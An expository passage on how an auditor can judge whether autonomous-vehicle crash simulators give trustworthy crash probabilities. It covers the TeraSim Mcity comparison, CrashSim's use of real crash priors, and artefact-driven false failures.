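A simulator is more trustworthy if it reproduces frequencies that its designers didn't use to build it. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment, Part II*, a simulation of Mcity, a test facility in Michigan, produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021. The simulator's design may partly explain this agreement. According to the companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), the designers based the simulated drivers' mistakes on how often each mistake contributes to real crashes of each type. They also assumed that doubling the frequency of a mistake doubles the crashes it causes.

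An accurate overall rate can also hide errors that cancel out, such as too many collisions at junctions and too few with pedestrians. *Part I* gives cut-ins, red-light violations, left turns across traffic and conflicts at roundabouts as examples of dangerous events. Accurate simulated rates for those events would be little evidence that the simulator is accurate for children outside a school. For the robotaxi, the auditor would want to compare simulated and observed frequencies for pedestrians in particular, at similar places and times of day.

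*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared crashes from two existing generators, Strive and LD-scene, with reconstructions of real crashes. Real drivers braked increasingly hard in the last seconds before impact, but the generated vehicles mostly kept accelerating into the conflict and showed little emergency response. Simulated road users who never try to avoid a collision will turn some near misses into crashes, so a probability based on them would be too high.

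Peng and colleagues' generator, CrashSim, finds a real crash that resembles the current scene and uses its timing and movements to guide the simulated traffic. It reproduced real braking, points of impact and the mix of 16 crash types more closely than the other two did. The researchers used it to build a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near crashes. The set is useful for testing how a planner responds to danger, but they deliberately filled it with dangerous scenes, so the share that end in a crash does not estimate the real-world probability of a crash.

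Some simulated failures are caused by faults in the simulation. *WM-Cov* (2026) examined 1,219 events from TeraSim, the platform behind the Michigan comparison, and classified 230 as valid failures of the driving system, 299 as valid dangerous events without a failure, and 690 as failures caused by simulation artefacts. An auditor who counted all 920 failures would get four times the valid number, an error as large as the disputed one in the robotaxi's estimate. Before using a count, the auditor should inspect a random sample of the simulated events and correct the total for the share that could not have happened on a real street.
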